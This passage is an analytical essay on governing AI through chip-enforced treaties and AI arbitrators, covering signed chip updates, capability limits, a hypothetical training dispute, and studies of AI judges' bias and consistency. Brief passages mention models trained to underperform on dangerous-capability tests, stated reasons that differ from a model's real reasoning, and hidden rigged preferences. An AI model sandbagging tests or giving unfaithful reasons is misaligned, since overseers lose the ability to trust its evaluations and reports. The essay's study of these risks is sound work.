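The chips would accept a new set of rules only if it carried the right digital signatures. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a few major states or blocs act as approvers, and all of them have to sign each change. Every version of the rules expires after a fixed time, such as three months, and a chip without a current version stops working, so owners have to install updates. A majority of approvers could extend the existing version, so that no single approver could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

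Even under a majority rule, two of three approvers could blackmail the third by refusing an extension until it gave them what they wanted. If one signature were enough for an extension, an approver could publicly accept stricter rules while secretly keeping its own chips on the old ones. A permanent minimum set of permitted uses would weaken these threats, because chips whose rules had expired could still do ordinary work. But Aarne and Petrie expect this to be hard to build in early versions.

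Most of the system exists only as a design. Petrie and colleagues thought in April 2025 that good enough physical security and verification methods could take several years to develop, and Patell and Guest repeated that estimate in February 2026. Engineers can adapt some existing security features, but these mostly protect commercial secrets and weren't designed to withstand a hostile government. An international body would also have to oversee the factories. If it tested one in every 1,000 finished devices, it would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10% chance if 100 were compromised.

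### A limit that someone can measure

AI agents and chips can't obey a limit that nobody can measure. OpenAI faced this problem in November 2026, when its leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become. Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change as safeguards improved.

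OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the shared measure, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text, so a lower score is better. Developers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss. According to OpenAI's own figures, given in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76.

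Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that the companies' scores are not comparable, because each company tests its models on its own private computer code. A company could get round a limit by choosing harder code, which would make its model seem weaker. The score also measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. A limit on pretraining alone could push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Kaplan thought this might be more dangerous.

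Suppose the companies had agreed to stay above a loss of 0.76, and one of them released a far more capable model with a loss of 0.80. An arbitrator would have to find that the company had kept the agreement. If the agreement banned "dangerously capable" models, the arbitrator could rule against almost any model or none, and the loser could reasonably say that it couldn't have known the limit. A shared test run by outsiders would help. Kaplan's post raised the idea of placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

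Computation is easier to measure than capability, but better methods get more capability from the same computation, so a cap that is strict today may be loose in two years. Tests of dangerous abilities come closer to what the parties care about, but developers could train models to do badly on them, and Petrie and colleagues consider preventing this an unsolved problem. The parties would probably need a precise limit on computation and regular talks about lowering it.

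### A dispute over a training run

Suppose states A and B agree that neither will use more than 100 units of computation to train a model, and that an AI arbitrator will hear complaints. B pretrains a model with 80 units, then uses 40 more on reinforcement learning: 30 to generate practice answers and 10 to adjust the model's weights. A says B used 120 units, but B argues that generating answers is not training, so it used only 90.

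B can use the chips' signed reports to prove how much training it did on those chips without revealing how its model works, but the reports cannot rule out further training on chips outside the system. If A suspects a hidden data centre, it will need other evidence, such as electricity records or satellite images, and it may not want B to learn how it got that evidence. The arbitrator could rule on the registered chips at once and send inspectors to look for others.

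The legal question is what "training" means, because the treaty doesn't define it. The arbitrator reads the preamble, which says the cap exists to limit what models can do, and finds that the practice answers count as training because they made the model more capable. B has therefore exceeded the cap by 20. The arbitrator orders B to stop training the model and to keep it out of use until A and B agree on safety tests.

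What happens next depends on the kind of agreement. If the chips only verify compliance, they do nothing to enforce the ruling. B can obey, or it can carry on and see whether A retaliates or starts its own larger training run. The ruling then works much like a World Court judgment, though with better evidence behind it. Both sides, and any allies, learn from it who broke the agreement.

Even if chips enforce the rules, someone has to turn the ruling into an instruction the chips accept. B is an approver, so it can refuse to sign an update that stops its own model. This would give the loser a veto, like the one powerful states have in the UN Security Council. A and B could avoid this by writing the remedy into the original rules. Their chips would then pause training of any model named in a ruling, as long as they could confirm that the ruling came from the agreed arbitrator. B would have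 consented in advance, so the chips would not need its approval after the ruling.

Treaty-following agents would work alongside the chips. If the agents managed B's data centres, they would read the ruling and decline to schedule more training. B's engineers could start the training themselves, but the chips would stop them. The chips might miss a slightly altered copy of the model, but an agent that understood the ruling could recognise that B was evading it.

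B should be able to appeal to human judges, and the model should stay paused while they decide. Suppose a 30-day pause would cause an innocent B a loss of 1, and letting a guilty B continue would cause A a loss of 20. If both losses matter equally, a pause is worthwhile when the chance that B is guilty exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. B might never recover from having the model erased, so the chips could pause it automatically but leave any permanent step to people. The pause should also end after, say, 60 days unless the appeal judges renew it, so that a mistaken ruling doesn't stay in force because the judges are slow.

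### Other chips and other agents

A government could sign such a treaty and do the forbidden work elsewhere, using ordinary chips, agents that ignore the treaty, or a private company that claims to be acting alone. The world already has large stocks of ordinary AI chips, and Aarne and Petrie accept that some computing power will always escape control. Their system is meant to govern only the largest models, which need too many chips to hide easily. Inspectors could register chip factories and data centres, and intelligence agencies could look for unexplained purchases or unusual demand for electricity. A state that openly resumed making ordinary chips would need time to produce enough of them, giving others a chance to respond.

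This answer is fairly convincing for a large training run but much weaker for agents. Running a few disobedient agents takes far less computing power than training a leading model, and a government may need only a few to attack a rival's power grid. An arbitrator should therefore be more confident that the losing government has stopped training than that it has stopped using a particular kind of agent.

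Companies cannot sign treaties, but Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that a treaty could oblige each state to regulate the agents its companies deploy. Companies could also bind their own agents to a shared code without waiting for governments. Two rival developers might do this sooner than two rival states, since a court could enforce a contract between them.

### Wrong rulings and captured updates

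Automatic enforcement removes the delay in which people could notice mistakes. A forged signal or a faulty ruling could shut down computers that hospitals and armies depend on. Patell and Guest compare automatic enforcement to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If any participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest are unsure whether an automatic penalty should have a similar way to stop it. A false alarm could be disastrous if nobody could stop the penalty, but a powerful state might use that option to escape a penalty it deserved.

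Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China denied that this was valid. The sanctions were supposed to return automatically, but governments still had to apply them, and some refused. Chips built to obey a ruling would enforce it without waiting for governments to act. That would make correct rulings more dependable, but it would also make wrong ones more dangerous.

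Whoever controls the updates could also do more harm than any single ruling. Aarne and Petrie warn that a large majority of states might pass rules that slowed a type of chip or model used mainly by one country. Requiring every major state's signature prevents this, but it also lets the most reckless of them block new safeguards. The arbitrator should have no power to write rules. If it could only trigger remedies that the parties had already approved, such as a time-limited pause, someone who stole its signing key could cause delays but couldn't rewrite the treaty.

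Rivals might also fear a secret flaw in the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that every device could contain two guarantee processors, one supplied by each bloc, and lock if the two disagreed. Neither bloc could then cheat through its own processor alone. The extra hardware might raise the cost of the security features from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

### Why the strongest state might bind itself

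Patell and Guest give the state that is ahead in AI a selfish reason to bind itself, even though it seems to have the least to gain from doing so. Like Katzke and Futerman, they warn that a rival might attack the United States to stop it from gaining overwhelming power. The United States could therefore make itself safer by committing not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could easily do so.

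Promises would do little by themselves, and neither would spending money to look sincere. If an aggressive government stood to gain 100 from dominating its rivals, it could give up 30 now to appear peaceful, attack later, and still come out 70 ahead, so the sacrifice wouldn't show that it was peaceful. Attacking would have to trigger a loss of at least 100 to deter it. But AI might make the leading state so rich that a penalty that looks enormous today would seem trivial by the time it mattered. The government that made the commitment could also lose an election to opponents who regretted it.

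Patell and Guest discuss several ways to make a commitment more believable. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of its AI models. More speculatively, it could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. It could also set some important assets to lock automatically if it attacked first. But a state could get around any of these commitments by using AI that obeys the commitment to develop AI that does not. A commitment would have to cover each new generation of systems, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

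A rival may not need complete reassurance, though. Suppose it would lose 100 if the United States overwhelmed it, and 30 by fighting now to prevent that. It will fight only if it thinks the chance of being overwhelmed is above 30%. Measures that reduced its estimate from 40% to 25% would prevent the war, even though the rival would still distrust the United States.

Submitting to an arbitrator could be one such measure. If a leading state let rulings pause its own training, its rivals would have some protection that did not depend on its goodwill. Aarne and Petrie expect the leader to prefer a narrower promise not to undermine other states' security, and states that are behind to push for limits on AI development itself. Those states have the most bargaining power while their armies and economies still matter to the leader, so they would do best to negotiate the limits, and the arbitrator's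 power over the chips, before they fall far behind.

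## Whether rivals could trust the same AI to judge them

Two rivals willing to let an arbitrator pause their chips would still have to agree on the arbitrator. Human tribunals have long had ways to gain the trust of parties that distrust each other. In traditional arbitration between states, each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. Either side can usually challenge an arbitrator who has a conflict of interest. The tribunal gives reasons for its decision, so the loser can check whether it addressed the arguments. Even the World Court, whose judges serve fixed terms, lets a state with no judge of its own nationality appoint one for its case.

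These practices help secure consent, but they don't guarantee compliance. Ethiopia appointed two of the five commissioners who drew its border with Eritrea. Both joined the unanimous decision, but Ethiopia still refused to carry it out. China declined to appoint anyone in the South China Sea case, so the president of the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg, a Japanese former diplomat, chose arbitrators for the empty seats. Chinese officials later cited those appointments as a sign of bias.

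If a single AI model decides the case, neither side has its own arbitrator on the panel. The model also has no career or finances for a suspicious party to investigate, though its developer does.

### Do states obey the judges they control?

Posner and Yoo argued in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005) that states are more likely to obey tribunals they control than independent ones. An arbitrator whom two states choose for one dispute hopes to be chosen again, so he has reason to give a ruling that both can accept. A judge with a fixed term and compulsory jurisdiction doesn't need to please either side. Such a judge may follow moral ideals or the interests of other states, and the loser may then refuse to comply.

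They scored each tribunal's independence from 0 to 5, with one point for each of these features: it can judge a state that hasn't agreed to the particular case, it doesn't guarantee any party a judge of its own nationality, it is permanent, its judges' terms outlast the dispute, and third parties may intervene. The table shows these scores beside the compliance rates they collected. For the WTO and its predecessor, the GATT, the rate is the share of complaints that ended in a full concession, including settlements.

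| Tribunal | Independence | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration between states, 1880–1899 | 0 | 44–94% |
| GATT | 0 | 38% |
| World Court, cases by special consent | 2 | 72% |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | 3 | 4% |
| World Court, compulsory jurisdiction | 4 | 40% |
| EU Court of Justice | 4 | 82% |
| European Court of Human Rights | 4 | 80% |
| WTO | 5 | 66% |

The table as a whole doesn't show that control improves compliance. Posner and Yoo concluded that it does by setting aside the two European courts, which they thought resembled domestic courts because Europe is a political community. They also discounted the WTO, arguing that it had done no better than the GATT once one allowed for the growth of trade and trade law.

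Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, replied that the three excluded tribunals were the clearest counterexamples. The WTO then had 147 members, which hardly formed a political community. Like Downs and colleagues, Helfer and Slaughter warned that a high compliance rate may only mean that states promised little. The gap between the two kinds of World Court case is better evidence for Posner and Yoo, though Llamzon's later findings weaken that evidence.

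Helfer and Slaughter make the stronger general argument. But they conceded that tribunals under the parties' control may work as well as independent ones in disputes between two states, because each state can retaliate directly against the other. When many states are involved, retaliation is harder to target, and an independent tribunal does more to make everyone's promises believable. A tribunal controlled by the parties would therefore suit a treaty between two leading AI powers, but an independent one would be better for a treaty among 30 countries.

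States can also restrain judges they don't control by writing precise rules, prescribing how judges should interpret them, limiting the remedies and controlling the budget. The United States and the European Communities could informally veto candidates for the WTO's Appellate Body. Helfer and Slaughter call this combination "constrained independence".

An AI arbitrator would need such constraints because the hope of another appointment can't influence a model. It can influence the developer, but arbitration fees would be small compared with what the developer's home government could offer or take away. The incentive that Posner and Yoo rely on might therefore lead the developer to favour one of the parties. The founders would have to settle the rules, the method of interpretation and the permitted remedies in advance, then stop anyone from adjusting the model during a case.

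### How a model decided a war-crimes appeal

Two decades after his article with Yoo, Eric Posner tested how AI models judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, an appeal that 31 American federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments. The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supplied an army that attacked civilians, and the question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he aimed his help specifically at the crimes.

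The file contained a precedent that either supported the defendant's conviction or undermined it. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat or an unrepentant Serb, a difference the experimenters considered legally irrelevant. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran published.

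| Who decided | Precedent supports conviction | Precedent undermines it | Remorseful Croat | Unrepentant Serb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |

GPT-4o followed the precedent more than the judges did and showed no clear reaction to the defendant's character. The judges were much harder on the unrepentant Serb. The defendant's remorse and nationality varied together, so the experiment can't show which influenced the judges. The sample was small, and the judges had only an hour.

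But GPT-4o also upheld about three-quarters of the convictions that the precedent undermined. Posner and Saran suspect that it was biased towards affirming the lower court, perhaps because most real appeals fail. A state that wanted to use an AI for appeals would need to know about such a bias, since it would favour whoever won the first ruling.

They doubted that following the law so closely made GPT-4o a better judge. It decided much as students did, and few people would replace experienced judges with students. Experienced judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid a result that the public would find unjust or absurd. But rivals may care more about predictability than wisdom. A judge that ignores the parties' characters would also obviously appeal to the less popular party.

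A rigid judge is a problem if Posner and Yoo are right that successful arbitrators adjust their rulings to what both sides will accept. GPT-4o was hard to sway. When the researchers told it that real judges consider sympathy, it often mentioned the Croat's later work for reconciliation but dismissed it. In the version where precedent conflicted with sympathy, they told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges weigh consequences as well as rules. It still upheld the conviction every time, citing consequences as reasons to follow the rule. Parties that want political judgement might therefore let the AI decide who broke the agreement and leave the remedy to humans.

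Newer models mostly behaved the same way. Posner and Saran repeated the test 14 times with various models and settings, including Gemini 3 Pro, and in 12 of the repeats the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But some models reacted to the defendant's character, so a finding about one model may not apply to another.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes a second experiment with a more ordinary case, about which American state's law should govern compensation after a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same case were correct only 52% of the time. Many of them seem to have avoided a law that would have capped a badly injured woman's compensation. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%.

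The experimenters decided what counted as correct, and one of the two legal tests arguably gave judges some discretion. GPT-5's score therefore shows that it can apply a fairly clear rule without mistakes. Rivals are more likely to need an arbitrator when the rule is unclear, as in the dispute over whether generating practice answers counts as training.

### Which country the model favours

Studies of national bias mostly test models' opinions, not their rulings on a case file, but the results would still worry a government. *Echoes of Power* (2025) put 50 questions about international affairs to ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek, and found that each model's answers reflected the interests and outlook of the country where it was developed.

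Such bias is hard to measure because some models agree with almost any statement, so they would look pro-Chinese if the statements were pro-Chinese. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by also giving the models the reverse of each statement. They collected 19,712 responses in two languages. The developer's country, the language of the question and the subject influenced the answers about equally. Every model, including the American ones, leaned more towards China when questioned in Mandarin.

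The bias seems to arise in post-training, when developers take a base model trained to predict text and teach it how to respond to people. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions, using questions that forced a choice between two countries. Post-training moved six of the seven towards their developer's country or region. The French model Mistral became pro-French only when the questions were in French.

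Telling a model to be fair may not help much. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on historical events that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China described differently. The models favoured particular national accounts, and simple instructions to avoid bias had a limited effect. When the researchers swapped the labels showing which country held which view, some models detected the inconsistency, while others became more biased.

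Rivals could adapt this method to test an arbitrator. They would write a set of border disputes, run each one, then swap the two states' names and run it again. A neutral model should favour the same evidence both times, so the land should go to the other state after the swap. The disputes should be invented, because a model may recognise a real one, such as Bakassi or the South China Sea, and repeat what it has read. The parties should also run each case in both their languages. If the winner changed with the language, choosing the language of the proceedings would partly decide the case.

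A detailed case file might reduce national bias by giving the model more to rely on than general impressions. GPT-4o's similar treatment of the Croat and the Serb is mildly encouraging. But neither Croatia nor Serbia had built the model, and a dispute between the United States and China would be a harder test.

### Whether the answer stays the same

A ruling loses authority if the same arbitrator would decide the case differently on a second reading. Posner and Saran describe a 2025 experiment in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 who should win hypothetical legal disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions, even when the wording was identical and the randomness setting was zero. Other researchers found that small changes in wording often altered older models' legal answers.

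The war-crimes appeal shows how much the instructions can matter. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 judges would vote instead of deciding the case itself, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version, whatever the precedent. Telling it to consider sympathy also removed the effect of the precedent, though sympathy itself still had no effect. GPT-4.1 followed the precedent at one randomness setting and tended to rule against it at another.

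GPT-5 was perfectly stable in the car-accident case, with 25 correct answers in each of eight versions. This is a large improvement, but the case had a clear answer, and GPT-5 might not be as stable when the question is close.

The order of the arguments can also affect the ruling. Researchers have known since 2023 that some language models, when grading other models' answers, favour whichever answer they read first. An arbitrator usually reads the claimant's case before the reply, so this bias could systematically help claimants. The parties can easily check for it by running the case in both orders.

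They could also agree to use a ruling only if it stayed the same across several rewordings, both orders and both languages, and to send the rest to humans. Requiring the two model versions in Wolters Kluwer's comparison to agree would have sent 11 of the 99 disputes to a human. A human might find those cases just as difficult, but whoever lost under an AI ruling would at least know that the result hadn't depended on a choice of words.

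### Replacing the arbitrators each side appoints

Two states in a dispute can still agree on who should judge it. In the nineteenth century, Tsar Alexander of Russia arbitrated a dispute between Britain and the United States over the treaty that ended the War of 1812. Posner and Yoo explain that a ruler in this position had to deal with both states afterwards and so had reason to be fair. With an AI, both sides can instead run as many test cases as they like before they agree to use it.

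Rivals could choose an AI arbitrator together by elimination. Suppose a neutral institute certifies nine models. Each side tests them privately and strikes out three, and a public draw picks one of those remaining. This lets each side exclude the models it fears most without letting either pick its favourite.

The developer's home government might still pressure the developer, or order it to release a slightly altered version. The parties could reduce this risk by choosing an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and keeping copies on machines in a neutral country, where the developer could not change them. If most of the national leaning comes from post-training, as Bladon and Bent's result suggests, the rivals could go further and post-train a base model together. They would have to agree on thousands of examples of good judging, which might reopen the quarrel the arbitrator was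 supposed to settle, but they could do this before any particular case gave them a stake in the answers.

A panel of three models would look more like traditional arbitration. Each side would supply one, and they would choose the third jointly. For a dispute over how to divide something, the panel should take the middle of the three answers, not the average. Suppose the models recommend giving side A 70%, 50% and 40% of a fishing ground. The middle answer is 50%, and the average is 53%. If A supplies a partisan model that recommends 95% instead of 70%, the middle answer is still 50%, but the average rises to 62%. Each side therefore gains little by supplying a partisan model. On a yes-or-no question, two partisan models would vote on opposite sides, and the third would decide alone.

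Three models also make fewer mistakes than one, but only if their mistakes differ. If each is wrong in 10% of cases and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8%. If half of each model's errors come from a fault that all three share, the majority is wrong in about 5.8%. If they share every fault, a panel is no better than a single model. Models from rival countries may share much of their training text, so coming from different countries doesn't make their errors independent.

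Three copies of one model would share all their faults, whereas a thousand human judges wouldn't all misread a clause in the same way. A shared fault could make the model favour one party in every dispute, the pattern that led many players to ignore the arbiter in Van Huyck's experiment. But a consistent fault is easier to find, and once someone notices it, the parties can correct every copy and identify the past rulings that need review.

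The parties could instead give each side a veto over new versions. The approved version would stay in force until both agreed to replace it, with human arbitrators as the fallback. This would protect each side from an update it distrusts, but the longer a model stays in use, the more time each side has to learn how to exploit it.

### What the parties could verify

Once they have chosen a model, the parties need to know that this model decided the case. The table lists what they could check in late 2026.

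| What they want to know | How to check | Can they do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| The agreed model ran | Match its digital fingerprint and have secure hardware sign a record | Largely, if they can inspect the machines |
| It read the agreed evidence | Both sides sign a fingerprint of the complete file | Yes |
| A rerun gives the same ruling | Fix the software, hardware, settings and random numbers | Yes on machines they control, but seldom through a commercial service |
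| Nobody trained in a hidden preference | Run mirrored cases and examine the training and the model's internal workings | Only in part |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. The parties can fingerprint the model's weights and the evidence before the hearing. Some processors can then run the model in a sealed area and sign a statement of what they ran. Researchers with physical access have broken several commercial versions of this technology, so rival states would also want guards, cameras and inspectors from both sides.

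Reproducing an AI's ruling by rerunning the model is difficult. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and even when they don't, tiny rounding differences between computers can change a word and eventually the conclusion. Engineers who control the whole system can remove this variation, though doing so usually slows the model. Customers of a commercial service have much less control. Posner and Saran, for instance, couldn't change GPT-5's randomness setting.

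None of these checks shows that the evidence is true or that the model is fair. A biased model will give the same biased ruling on every rerun. If the parties test 1,000 mirrored cases and find no favouritism, they can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than 0.3% of similar cases. But someone rigging the model would make the preference appear only in rare circumstances, such as a dispute over one particular reef, and the tests would probably miss it. Examining the training data and researching what happens inside models would help, but no existing method can prove that a large model has no hidden preference.

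### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A human tribunal publishes its reasons partly to show that it decided honestly. An AI can write fluent reasons, but Posner warned in an April 2026 lecture that those reasons may not be what produced its decision, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Many newer models work through a problem before answering, often in steps the user can't see, and some can solve hard problems without writing out the steps.

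For example, in the war-crimes appeal, the defendant's character did influence GPT-4o's answers when Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of a judge, but GPT-4o never mentioned this in its reasons. The human judges didn't mention sympathy in their reasons either, although it apparently influenced them. In about one case in ten, a human judge even gave reasons that supported the opposite result from the one the judge had chosen, a mistake GPT-4o didn't make.

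Published reasons are therefore weak evidence of motive for both humans and machines, but the parties can test an AI better. If its ruling lists the treaty's preamble as decisive, they can remove the preamble and rerun the case. If the result stays the same, the preamble probably wasn't essential. They can also change something that should be irrelevant, such as which state is richer, to see whether the ruling changes. Human judges can't be tested this way because they can't forget the original file. Reruns still wouldn't reveal every influence, since the parties can only test the ones they think of.

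Posner also said in the lecture that a human should make the choice in a close case, so that people can argue about it. Rivals might want this too, because if repeated runs of the AI split almost evenly, the loser will learn that it nearly won, and the ruling will look like luck. A human who made the final choice could at least explain it and take responsibility.

### Rehearsing against a copy

A lawyer can study a judge's past decisions but can't try out a speech on the judge a thousand times. Parties with copies of the AI arbitrator can do almost that. Some rehearsal is useful because it can lead to a settlement, as with the American Arbitration Association's simulator. The danger is that a party may find wording that sways the model without improving the argument.

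Suppose that in a close case each draft has a 30% chance of winning, depending on accidents of phrasing. A party that tests ten drafts beforehand has a 97% chance of finding at least one that wins. If the arbitrator always rules the same way on the same file, and the party has guessed its opponent's file correctly, the party can be confident that the draft will win again when submitted. This consistency lets the parties check a ruling, but it also makes testing drafts beforehand more effective.

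They could largely solve this by drawing the random numbers in public after both sides have filed. Anyone could use those numbers later to rerun the case exactly, but nobody could have rehearsed with them. A draft that had won by luck would again have only a 30% chance of winning. But a draft that swayed the model in most runs would keep its advantage, so the parties would need other defences too. A neutral clerk could restate both sides' arguments in a standard form, with each side checking the restatement of its own. The public draw could also choose among several approved models.

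Keeping the model secret would make rehearsal harder, but it would also stop the parties from inspecting the model and favour the state most likely to steal a copy. It is probably better to let both sides rehearse and to give the poorer one enough computing power to do it properly.

### Being neutral and being believed

Compliance depends on what the parties believe about the arbitrator. Posner and Yoo say that states will use tribunals and obey them only if they expect unbiased judgments. Even a neutral AI may never get a case if one side believes it is rigged. If both sides trust a biased AI, it could work well until somebody discovers the bias.

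How much trust a party needs depends on its alternatives. In the earlier land dispute, each side could expect a payoff of 2.5 without an arbitrator and 5 from a fair one. If A thinks there is a chance r that the AI will always rule for B, submitting the dispute is worth 5(1 − r) to A. A should therefore consent if r is below 50%, so even a very suspicious party might agree. But if A already holds the land and can expect 4.5 by staying put, it should consent only if r is below 10%. The side holding the land therefore needs far more reassurance, and its compliance matters most.

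Losing makes the loser more suspicious. Suppose A starts with a 20% suspicion that the AI is rigged to always rule against it, and a fair AI would rule for each side half the time. After one loss, A should raise its estimate to 33%, and after five in a row, to 89%, even though a fair AI would rule against A five times in a row about once in 32 times. An AI that decides many cases quickly could lose a party's trust within weeks. Mirrored test cases can help because they show whether the AI treats the two names alike, regardless of who had the stronger claims in the real disputes.

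Everyone could see that the spinner in McAdams and Nadler's experiment favoured nobody. A language model is far more capable but much harder to inspect, so its neutrality would have to be shown in other ways, such as through tests that both governments designed and signed before the first case. Records of those tests would also help a leader defend a loss to voters who already tend to think machine judges less fair than human ones.

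A loser can always say that someone tampered with the AI, just as losers accuse human judges of bias. This accusation matters most if allies and other bystanders believe it. The parties could give copies of the model to a dozen other governments and let each rerun the case. If every copy produced the same ruling as the original, the loser would find it hard to convince anyone that an intruder had altered the original.

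Reruns by outsiders would work for a border dispute based on maps and treaties. In a dispute over AI training, much of the evidence would be secret, and neither side would send it to a dozen governments. A few inspectors approved by both sides could instead rerun the case in a secure building. Everyone else would have to trust the inspectors' report of the result, so the rivals would still have to agree on which people to trust.
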